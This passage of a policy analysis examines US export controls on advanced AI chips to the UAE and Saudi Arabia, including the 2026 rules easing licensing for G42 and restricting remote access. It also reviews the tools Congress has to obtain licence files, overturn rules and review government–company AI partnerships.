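Covington advises exporters to look into customers' training plans before they ship. More generally, nobody may deal in a controlled item knowing that someone has violated the rules or is about to. Morgan Lewis adds that "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable.

The general rule's limits depend on what companies find out about their customers. Under licensing, officials with access to intelligence could look for a hidden Chinese user before the chips were shipped. An exporter can't see that intelligence and makes money from the sale.

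They also put few restrictions on ordinary cloud customers. Since 2009, BIS had held that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that rented G42's chips was therefore probably not an "end user" that had to be on the list. From July to November, a Chinese company could apparently have rented the chips for commercial work without anyone needing a licence.

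### The administration's case and the war with Iran

BIS presented the rule as recognition of the UAE's military partnership with the United States. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status only India shared at the time. BIS also wrote that the UAE had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the UAE was becoming more important to Washington's strategy towards Iran.

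On this view, the old status made little sense. Washington was relying on Emirati forces against Iran while treating the UAE as a missile concern and requiring American suppliers to apply for licences for equipment those forces needed. Licence reviews nominally take 90 days but often take longer, and a country under attack cannot easily wait that long.

The economic argument is that the UAE has, by BIS's count, invested over $1 trillion in the United States and has renewed its promise of matching investment in data centres. On diversion, BIS cited the UAE's export control system, which it called a regional leader. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country who works with Emirati authorities against smuggling networks.

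The military reasons support STA for the armed forces better than they support unlimited chips for G42, whose main business is commercial. But the war helped G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, make his case. He and other officials went directly to the White House after the operation began, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post. They cited India, which had gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

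Just Security found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments or offered concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Most of the safeguards BIS listed were already in place. If they were good enough in July 2026, it is hard to see why BIS had insisted on special conditions eight months earlier, unless the UAE's value as an ally had changed.

The war also made the Gulf a riskier place to put the chips. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE in a video. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, missiles struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again.

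Before the war, companies took an average of about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. A Just Security analysis then assumed a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital costs. Under those assumptions, returns in the UAE fell below those in the United States. Different assumptions could change that result, and satellite images showed that work on Stargate UAE was continuing. Still, the rule may have removed the legal obstacle at about the time that physical danger became a larger one.

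### The staff warnings

Commerce Department career staff had warned against giving the UAE this access, but the administration ignored the warnings, according to five people cited in Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* (July 2026). Three were former officials with knowledge of the staff's reports, and the other two were familiar with the matter.

Political appointees are entitled to overrule their staff. The reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the main concern was AI chips in guarded data centres or smaller goods passing through Dubai's ports, which are much easier to divert. Still, the account makes it harder to argue that the rule simply reflected the experts' judgment that the UAE had become safe.

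On 5 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lutnick about the report, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee posted on its website. She asked whether Defense, State and Energy had helped assess the risks of the change and whether any had objected. She also asked for copies of any analysis of whether bodies linked to China's military or intelligence services could use G42's chips.

Warren's main argument was that every other A:5 member belongs to at least one of the four international groups that coordinate export controls, while the UAE belongs to none and has not tried to join. Members of those groups agree on which goods to control, so membership is some evidence about a government's rules that does not depend on its friendship with Washington. By that standard, the Indian precedent is weak. But Warren overstated what G42 received, since its approval covers advanced computing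 items and no other sensitive technology.

Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked more bluntly in a letter of 19 August whether State, Energy and Defense had signed off on the change or Commerce had decided alone (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked to receive by 2 September the departments' recommendations, including any dissent, and the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls. They also asked whether the president or his staff had requested the change, and what the UAE had done differently, particularly towards China. Both letters raised the investment linked to Sheikh Tahnoon in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

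The voting procedure for licences does not apply when BIS writes a rule, so Defense had no formal appeals process for challenging this one. Someone may still have asked for its opinion, and the letters were meant to establish whether anyone did.

### The November rule on remote access

Four months after the UAE rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap on remote access with an interim final rule. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public comment deadline of 19 January 2027. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Treasury does not review licence applications.

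The data-centre control covers data centres "wherever located", including in the Gulf, that supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly described it as covering sites in the arms-embargoed countries themselves.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. At 40,000 TPP per chip, that is 300 GB300s, or just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip servers, and less than 1 percent of G42's 2025 approval. An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several sites if it runs those sites as one linked system.

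BIS put the new control in part 744, so G42, Microsoft and the other listed recipients must comply with it. If G42 wanted to rent 1,000 GB300s to a Chinese AI developer, it would need a licence even if the chips had arrived without one, and Defense and Energy would again have a say in whether to grant it. Data centres that provided such services before the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

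This restores the government's control over one important use of Gulf data centres, so Just Security's criticism of the July rule, written before November, is partly out of date. The new control is firmer than the old conditions in one respect, because it is public and applies to every operator. It doesn't restore limits on how many chips G42 can buy, security requirements for its sites or advance review of its orders. It also relies on operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers, so a Chinese company using a shell company in Singapore would evade it if the operator failed to notice.

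BIS gave itself a way to put pressure on governments. It said that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under the EAR. For the UAE, a lower status could mean losing its place in Country Group A:5.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. In those countries, companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if exporters report the transactions. BIS set no such reporting condition for licence-free chips in the UAE, although Warren's letter described the country as a leading hub for diverting controlled technology to China and the Middle East.

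It is less clear whether exporters still need a licence to sell the most powerful chips to unlisted buyers in the UAE. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based that requirement on the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it repealed in November. But BIS described the five new countries as an addition to "the current license requirements", which suggests that it meant to keep the requirement for the UAE. An exporter would be wise to confirm this before shipping to an unlisted Emirati company.

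### Saudi Arabia is still waiting

Humain and G42 received identical approvals in November 2025, but only G42's suppliers later stopped needing licences. Saudi Arabia remains in Country Group D:4, so Humain's suppliers must still apply for them, and officials can limit the number of chips and set conditions on their use. The US government therefore now has more control over new chips for Humain than over new chips for G42, even though G42's ties to China worried it more.

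Licensing has not stopped Humain from building. At the end of August 2026, the company and its American partners announced that a system using AMD's MI355X chips was running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain sells computing power abroad, so the November rule also applies to it if it takes on large Chinese customers.

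Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for what the UAE got, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE alone. Morgan Lewis advises companies to treat the UAE rule as the template for such deals. Saudi Arabia, which has pledged $1 trillion, could offer investment on a scale similar to the UAE's. Warren asked Lutnick whether BIS planned to add to A:5 any more countries that belong to none of the export control groups.

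## What can Congress already find out and demand?

Congress can see much of what BIS knows about a chip licence, but it cannot easily block the licence. Under ECRA, the chair or the senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand licence files, and the full committee can vote to publish them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish files for China in November 2026, but it has not done so for the Gulf. Congress can also vote to overturn a general rule such as the one for the UAE, although the president can veto the measure. Requests from minority members have produced few public answers. Democrats, who made most of the recent requests, will control both chambers from January 2027.

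### Who may see a licence

ECRA's confidentiality clause, section 1761(h), is the main reason so little is public about the Gulf approvals. The clause, codified in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires BIS to withhold licence applications, licences, its decisions and evidence from its investigations. Only the Secretary of Commerce can make an exception, by finding that release is in the national interest. The clause also covers requests for advisory opinions, so a company's request to join the list of approved UAE recipients is confidential.

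Outsiders cannot get export licence details through a Freedom of Information Act request. In 1985, when an earlier export control statute was in force, Richard Lessner asked the Commerce Department for the names of companies licensed to export to the Soviet Union. The department refused, and a federal appeals court agreed that even the names were exempt from disclosure, according to the opinion on Justia. Companies have a fair reason to want secrecy because a licence shows the buyer, quantity and price.

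Congress has much broader rights to information. "Any information obtained at any time" under the export control rules "shall be made available" to a committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction if its chair or ranking minority member asks. The ranking member is the most senior member from the minority party, so the president's opponents can always make a request through either the chair or the ranking member. Other members have no such right. GAO can also obtain the information, within the limits that govern its audits.

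A legislator who receives information that a company submitted in confidence may publish it only if the full committee first determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". The clause does not define that phrase or require the Commerce Department's consent.

The clause sets no deadline or penalty, so legislators choose the due dates in their letters themselves. It also leaves unclear how far "information obtained" extends to papers that officials wrote themselves. Two senior Democrats take the clause to cover approvals, conditions and the evidence behind a decision, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). The statute supports that reading for licences, because it lists "license determinations" among the information it covers. It is less clear whether the clause covers internal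 memos about a general rule.

### The release of the China licences

The House Foreign Affairs Committee made its fullest use of the clause on 19 November 2026, when its chairman, the Florida Republican Brian Mast, released records showing that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in ECRA's history.

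The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, though it added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) that over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies. The four companies did account for 31 percent of the approvals, but the records do not show that the chips were sent. As of 11 May, the records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped", and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified that there had been "very few" shipments.

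The records also let outsiders check details that BIS normally keeps secret. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and links to sanctioned companies. Neither firm answered CNBC's questions, and Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales to them.

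BIS replied that it had given Congress information on denials too, and that several agencies take part in each decision. Nvidia said its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" after a review that took more than six months, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said it complied with the law. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four, which did not look indiscriminate.

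None of these responses challenged the committee's right to publish. Mast's press release attributes the publication to the chairman's authority, but ECRA gives the decision to the full committee, and Inquisitr reports that members voted that day. A company would struggle to sue over such a publication, because the Constitution protects legislators from lawsuits over their official acts.

The committee had published licence data before, under both parties:

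| Release | House majority | Licences covered | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Democratic | Suppliers to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, November 2020 to April 2021 | 301 licences worth about $103 billion |
| 2023 | Republican | Sales to blacklisted Chinese companies, early 2022 | 192 licences worth more than $23 billion |
| November 2026 | Republican | AI chips for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | Named buyers, with numbers of chips |

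The 2021 case shows that the minority can get data released if the majority agrees. Michael McCaul, then the committee's senior Republican, asked for the release, and the Democratic-controlled committee voted in favour, as *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* reported. The vote came five months after the Commerce Department handed over the data.

BIS objected at the time that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process", according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* (2021). The objection has some merit. Exporters tend to apply for licences they expect to get, and many licences are never fully used, as VnExpress' *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* noted of the later release. But these are better reasons to publish shipments and denials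 alongside approvals than to publish nothing.

### Could a committee publish the Gulf licences?

Because the confidentiality clause applies to every destination, a committee could request the licences for G42, Humain, Microsoft and Oracle, read the conditions and vote to publish them. That would answer most of the questions the Commerce Department left open in November 2025, such as how the companies must check their customers and whether inspectors can enter the data centres.

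Whether disclosure serves the national interest is harder to judge for the Gulf than for China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are US partners, and their governments may have given assurances on the understanding that they would stay private. Some conditions may also describe a site's security measures. A committee could address many of these concerns by publishing the general standards and withholding the rest. G42, which calls its own security "gold-standard", might benefit from a release that confirmed that claim.

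The July 2026 rule has reduced the information Congress can request about chip exports to the UAE. G42's suppliers no longer send BIS a purchase order or accept licence conditions, and Congress can obtain only information that BIS has. BIS can inspect companies' records, but the clause does not let a committee require it to. Legislators can therefore learn more about new chips for Humain, which still needs licences, than about new chips for G42.

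### What Warren and Meeks have asked for

On 22 December 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks invoked the clause together. As the senior Democrats on Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, each had the right to do so. They gave Kessler until 12 January 2026 to provide information on the decision to sell H200s to China. They also asked to see each approved licence within 48 hours and to be briefed, before any approval, on the chips' military potential and allies' reactions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Lawmakers want US to disclose any approvals of Nvidia H200 China licences*.

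Their letter cited the November approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, worth an estimated $1 billion, as part of the same "deeply concerning pattern", but did not request the Gulf licences themselves. There is no public sign of a reply. Ten months after the legislators' deadline, BIS gave Congress the China data that Mast published, though it may have handed over some of it earlier.

Warren invoked the clause again in July 2026, over a gap in the rules for foundries, the factories that make chips other companies design. Huawei had used a shell company to order advanced chips, possibly millions of them, from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. In January 2025, BIS told foundries to presume that advanced chips needed a licence unless the foundry carried out certain checks. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), that safeguard depended on the worldwide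 licence requirement in the AI diffusion rule, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

Warren set a deadline of 7 August, and again no reply is public. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the presumptions for foundries in the same rule that restricted remote access, but it is unclear whether her request contributed.

The Democrats' August letters about the UAE rule were ordinary requests that did not cite the clause. They mostly sought internal analysis and the other departments' opinions, which are harder to describe as information BIS "obtained". The administration would probably resist releasing these documents, arguing that officials need to advise each other candidly.

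Republicans had similar trouble under Biden. In 2022, McCaul publicly urged BIS to provide "legally required documents" before its new head testified (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Urges BIS to Provide Legally Required Documents Before Hill Testimony*). A ranking member who gets no answer has few options. A subpoena normally requires the chair or a majority of the committee, and the courts have not settled whether a ranking member could sue to enforce a right like this one.

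### Reports and advance notice

ECRA requires BIS to report to Congress every year on how it has carried out the act, including figures on licensing. The 2024 report was still missing in late July 2026, when Warren asked for it in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. BIS had already issued the 2025 report by then.

These reports give totals, from which Congress can learn little about any one buyer. In August 2025, Trump signed a law requiring a more detailed annual report. The House passed it by voice vote and the Senate passed it unanimously. For each application, BIS must list the item, its value, the end user and the decision, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. BIS must also report the date, place and result of its checks on how buyers use the goods. Only the aggregate statistics are public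 unless a full committee votes to release more.

The law covers only companies that are located in a country under a US arms embargo and appear on the Entity List or a similar list of military users, according to *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act* (2025). The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not under embargo, so it does not cover sales to G42 or Humain. MoFo's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025) adds that the law did not fundamentally change what Congress can request, but may get Congress the information faster and more regularly.

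ECRA also requires the president to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before amending the EAR, and to explain the "intent and rationale". The act sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no power to delay the change. The UAE rule amended the EAR, but it is not public whether the committees received proper notice. Democrats' questions in August suggest that any explanation did not satisfy them.

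This notice matters more for export controls than for most regulations because ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to take public comments and from the general law that lets people challenge agency decisions in court. For many export control rules, Congress is therefore the only outside body with a realistic chance of making officials explain their decisions.

### Overturning a rule

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule. The agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days, not counting long recesses, to use special procedures against the rule. These procedures prevent a filibuster in the Senate, so a simple majority there can pass a joint resolution of disapproval. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no effect, and the agency cannot reissue it in substantially the same form unless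 a new law authorizes it.

The president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The act therefore works best just after a change of president, when Congress and the new president both want to cancel the last administration's rules. It is much less useful against a rule the sitting president wants.

The act does not cover ordinary chip licences. Federal law treats a licence as a decision in a particular case, and the act excludes even rules "of particular applicability", which address a named party and its circumstances. Congress therefore could not have used it against the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain.

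The UAE rule is different because it changed what every exporter may send to the country. The administration might argue that the list of approved companies applies only to those companies, but the list is part of a much broader regulation. The administration's argument would be stronger if BIS later added a single company to the list.

Congress would have to reject the UAE rule as a whole, so it could not remove G42 and keep the easier treatment of equipment for the Emirati armed forces. The rule is still in force, so no resolution against it has become law. It is unclear whether any member introduced a resolution, and the Democrats' August letters do not mention one.

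On 12 May 2026, GAO held that the act covered the Commerce Department's order not to enforce the AI diffusion rule, but not yet the planned repeal. The department had relied on a test that courts use to decide when a company may sue an agency. GAO found the test irrelevant because the act protects Congress's right to review rules, not a private party's right to sue. It also rejected a comparison with earlier policies on prosecuting illegal border crossings. Those policies had changed how officials used their resources but left the underlying legal duties in place, whereas BIS had suspended an entire set of requirements.

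GAO did not decide whether BIS had the power to stop enforcing the rule, and its opinion did not restore the chip caps. The act bars courts from reviewing whether an agency complied with it. The opinion's practical use was to support a vote in Congress, which became largely pointless when BIS formally repealed the caps in November 2026.

The next Congress may get another chance to disapprove these rules. When a rule arrives too late in a session for Congress to have the full review period, the period restarts in the next session. The November rule on remote access should qualify. The UAE rule might, depending on how many days each chamber sits before the final adjournment. Disapproving the November rule would be an odd choice for critics of the Gulf sales, since it would remove the new limits on Chinese customers.

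### Hearings, subpoenas, money and confirmations

Hearings can produce facts faster than letters. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the BIS budget on 14 July 2026, Kessler gave the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove also asked whether he or Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty Financial or the president's family. Kessler said he had not, but did not answer for Lutnick, according to the letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026). She and Meeks put the question to Lutnick in writing a month later.

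Committees can also question companies. In December 2026, House Foreign Affairs interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its top lawyer, Tim Teter, on consecutive days. Teter answered questions under oath for nine and a half hours. According to the committee's summary, he said the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for the H200 sales. Nvidia then sought comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, and Teter passed on the Chinese companies' position in a call with US agencies, as *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026) reported.

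Consulting a buyer about licence conditions can be proper, since BIS needs to know whether they are workable. But the final text of a licence would not show that the buyer was consulted, so legislators who want to know how much G42 shaped its own conditions would have to ask the people involved.

A subpoena compels a witness to testify or hand over documents. In 1998, the House gave subpoena power to a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. Subpoenas work less well against the executive branch, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official for defying one, and a lawsuit to enforce it can outlast the Congress that brought it.

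Congress also controls BIS's budget. The administration requested a 147 percent increase in enforcement funding for 2027, according to Govly's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). Congress could make that money conditional on BIS producing its overdue report, or bar BIS from spending any money on a particular kind of approval. The Appropriations Committees write those terms, so Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs would need their help. The president would also have to sign the bill.

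The Senate can also seek commitments from nominees before it confirms them. Warren and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley pressed Lutnick before his hearing to say how he would strengthen export controls. Kessler promised at his hearing to "fully utilize the tools that Congress has given BIS". Warren quoted that promise back to him in July 2026, but the Senate had already confirmed him and could no longer withhold its vote. Acting officials can serve for a time without confirmation, as James Rockas did when he ran BIS during the licensing pause of early 2025.

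### What changes in January 2027

Meeks is in line to chair House Foreign Affairs, and Warren, as the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, would normally become its chair. Their right to request licence files will stay the same, because ECRA already gives it to ranking members. What they gain is control of the committees:

| Action | Democrats in 2026 | Democrats from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Request licence files | Yes, through ranking members | Yes, through chairs |
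| Publish them | Only with Republican votes | Yes, if their members agree |
| Call hearings and issue subpoenas | Mostly dependent on Republicans | Yes |
| Block a nominee | Only with Republican votes | Yes, in the Senate |
| Overturn a rule | Only with Republican votes, and subject to veto | Can pass a resolution, still subject to veto |

Republicans will keep the right to request files through their ranking members. The change of control may matter less than it seems on China, because Mast has already published licence data and questioned Nvidia. Meeks expects to question Nvidia more in 2027 about its China sales, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

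The difference could be larger for the UAE, where the Democrats' questions also concern the Trump family's business. Warren called for Lutnick and Kessler to testify about the UAE rule on the day it took effect (Senate Banking Committee, *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2026). As a minority member, she could not schedule that hearing. It was during the Nvidia scandal that the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, secured Lutnick's agreement to testify in November.

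The new chairs will have about three months before G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027. They can request whatever G42 has submitted about becoming an American company, and question Kessler before he decides whether the company has done enough, but they cannot make BIS end or extend the approval.

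## Who checks partnerships between AI companies and governments?

No single body checks these partnerships. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the president must notify Congress of large arms sales, but a partnership to build AI data centres is neither. It usually combines private contracts, a loosely worded statement by two governments and some export licences. Different officials handle each part, and Congress votes on none of them. The Abu Dhabi campus and Microsoft's investment in G42 both went ahead this way. The campus raises a further problem, because the Emirati official behind it reportedly also bought almost half of a Trump family company.

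### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 came with a binding security agreement between the two companies. They consulted the American and Emirati governments, but neither government was a party to the agreement, and its text is private. If G42 had gone back to buying Chinese equipment, Microsoft would have had the claim for breach of contract. Microsoft also stood to make money from the partnership, so it had reasons both to protect its reputation and to avoid a quarrel with G42.

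US officials went beyond consultation and influenced the deal's terms, without signing anything they would have had to send to Congress. Jonny Gannon, the CIA officer sent to assess G42, hinted to Emirati officials about possible links with China so that they could address those links, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, agreed to outside checks on the company's compliance.

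There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Microsoft's engineers work with G42 and Microsoft's president sits on G42's board, so Microsoft may notice problems that an official in Washington would miss. A contract can also cover matters that export law does not, such as whose equipment G42 buys for its other businesses. But nobody outside the two companies and the two governments can tell how strict the terms are or whether anyone has enforced them.

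In July 2024, three months after the announcement, two Republican House committee chairmen were still seeking basic information about the partnership. Michael McCaul, of Foreign Affairs, and John Moolenaar, of the committee on competition with China, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Reuters reported that they asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China and a briefing before the partnership's second phase, when Microsoft would transfer restricted chips and the files of trained AI models.

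Congress could have done little about the investment, because the United States had no general system in 2024 for reviewing American investments abroad, and Microsoft did not need permission to buy the shares. Exporting the chips required licences, but McCaul could only ask to see the files and could not veto a licence.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The campus is a bigger and less settled arrangement. Its main terms come from several places, and few of them are in a published document:

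| Term | What is known | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | G42 | Commerce Department announcement |
| Operators | OpenAI and Oracle, for the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE site | Company announcements |
| Share of computing power | One-fifth of imported chips for G42, the rest for US companies | Press reports of a draft |
| Reciprocal investment | The UAE matches its own data-centre building with investment in American sites | Government statements, without a published contract |
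| Security | "Robust US security standards" | The two governments' framework, which does not list them |

The division of chips was an important safeguard because it would have kept most of the computing power in American hands. BIS did not write it into the July 2026 rule. The division may still exist in a private contract or an understanding between the governments, but it isn't a legal limit that outsiders can cite.

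Emirati investors already fund OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to UAE Preferred, a site that promotes the partnership. So MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor, owns part of OpenAI, which is also a customer of the Abu Dhabi campus. These ties give OpenAI an interest in good relations with Abu Dhabi while Washington relies on American operators to monitor the site.

The governments' own document, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is only a few paragraphs long. It refers to "a set of joint commitments" but does not list them, and it does not mention chips. It includes a promise to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and it provides for a working group to be formed within 30 days to monitor progress. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) gives the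 same text, dated 16 May.

The group held its first interagency meeting ten months later, on 26 March 2026. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired it with the UAE's investment minister. The United States promised "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Officials also acknowledged G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment", its system for handling controlled technology. Within four months, BIS dropped the licence requirement for G42 without making that system a condition.

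Members of Congress learned of the campus at about the same time as the public, from announcements in Abu Dhabi. They could have stopped it only by passing a law. Under the Congressional Review Act, they could have challenged only the July 2026 rule, and by then G42 had been building for more than a year.

### Did Congress receive the framework?

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 is the main law against secret international commitments. It originally covered only binding agreements, but in 2022 Congress extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments", which include political commitments to a foreign government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), an instrument qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of the House Foreign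 Affairs Committee or Senate Foreign Relations Committee writes to the Secretary of State about it.

The framework looks like the kind of document Congress had in mind. The State Department considers whether an instrument matters to relations with another country, presents a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and interests Congress or the public. A five-gigawatt AI campus meets at least the first and last of these tests. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, said the two countries had signed an agreement. If they intended it to be legally binding, the duty to report it would be even clearer.

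The Secretary of State should have sent Congress the text of the framework by the end of June 2025 and published it within 120 days of its taking effect. It is unclear whether he did. On 30 January 2026, the State Department (2026) sent Congress a list of 12 non-binding instruments, none of them with the UAE. But those instruments date from November and December 2025, so the list doesn't show whether an earlier list included the framework.

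In an August 2026 letter posted by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion. The short version was already online, and Meeks would probably have known if the State Department had supplied a fuller text, because his committee receives the department's reports. The request therefore suggests that Congress had not seen the "joint commitments", if anyone ever wrote them down.

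Meeks could have sent a written request to the Secretary of State, which makes a non-binding instrument reportable regardless of how important the administration considers it. The senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee made such a request in April 2025 for the US arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department included the text in its report the next month. Meeks's August letter would not have had the same effect because he addressed it to the Commerce Secretary.

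Without such a request, the system relies heavily on the officials who made the deal. The agency that negotiates an instrument first judges whether it is significant enough to report, according to the State Department's rule in the Federal Register. A State Department official then approves the list for Congress. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) notes that agencies need State's permission to conclude a binding agreement but not a non-binding one. GAO found that the State Department had reported nearly a third of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. The department didn't track which agencies had caused the delays.

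The act also leaves out some of what matters most in AI partnerships:

- It exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.
- It requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but does not clearly require this for non-binding ones.
- It does not cover a contract between two companies, such as Microsoft's with G42.

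A written non-binding understanding between the US government and G42 itself might be covered, since the definition includes instruments with "foreign entities, including non-state actors". Even if it were, Congress would only get to read it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that transparency is not the same as consent. The State Department relied solely on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs for every non-binding instrument it had published through July 2026.

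### If G42 becomes an American company

G42 must "become" a US company by April 2027 to keep its licence-free access to chips. That requirement might seem to involve the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. CFIUS can impose conditions on a purchase, and the president can block it.

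CFIUS has power over foreigners who gain control of an American business, or who take certain smaller stakes in one that handles sensitive technology. But under G42's plan, Americans would buy most of a foreign company, and CFIUS generally has no power over such a purchase. Nor does it normally review a foreign company that sets up an American business from scratch. Whether CFIUS could examine the new G42 would depend on details that are not public, such as whether the company merged with an existing American firm and what rights its Emirati shareholders kept. Those rights matter because a minority shareholder who can appoint the chief executive, for example, may still control a company.

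The UAE has already had some success with CFIUS. On 31 March 2025 CFIUS cleared G42's investment in Cerebras, a Californian designer of AI chips. On 8 May the Treasury announced a "Known Investor" pilot to speed up reviews of trusted foreign investors, which the UAE had long sought, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*. Faster reviews for well-known investors are defensible, since CFIUS learns little from repeatedly examining the same fund's ownership. But CFIUS would then spend less time on investors such as MGX.

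Congress would have little say in any review. CFIUS keeps its files confidential and briefs legislators on a case after finishing it. If CFIUS had no jurisdiction over G42's conversion, the Commerce Department alone would judge whether the company had become American enough.

### The World Liberty Financial allegations

Donald Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Two transactions connect it to Sheikh Tahnoon, who was seeking chips for G42 at the time. The order of events is not in serious dispute:

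| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam Investment 1, a company backed by Tahnoon, agrees to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million | Wall Street Journal report |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office | Public event |
| March 2025 | MGX, which Tahnoon chairs, announces a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Company announcement |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will pay Binance in USD1, World Liberty's own digital currency | Company announcement |
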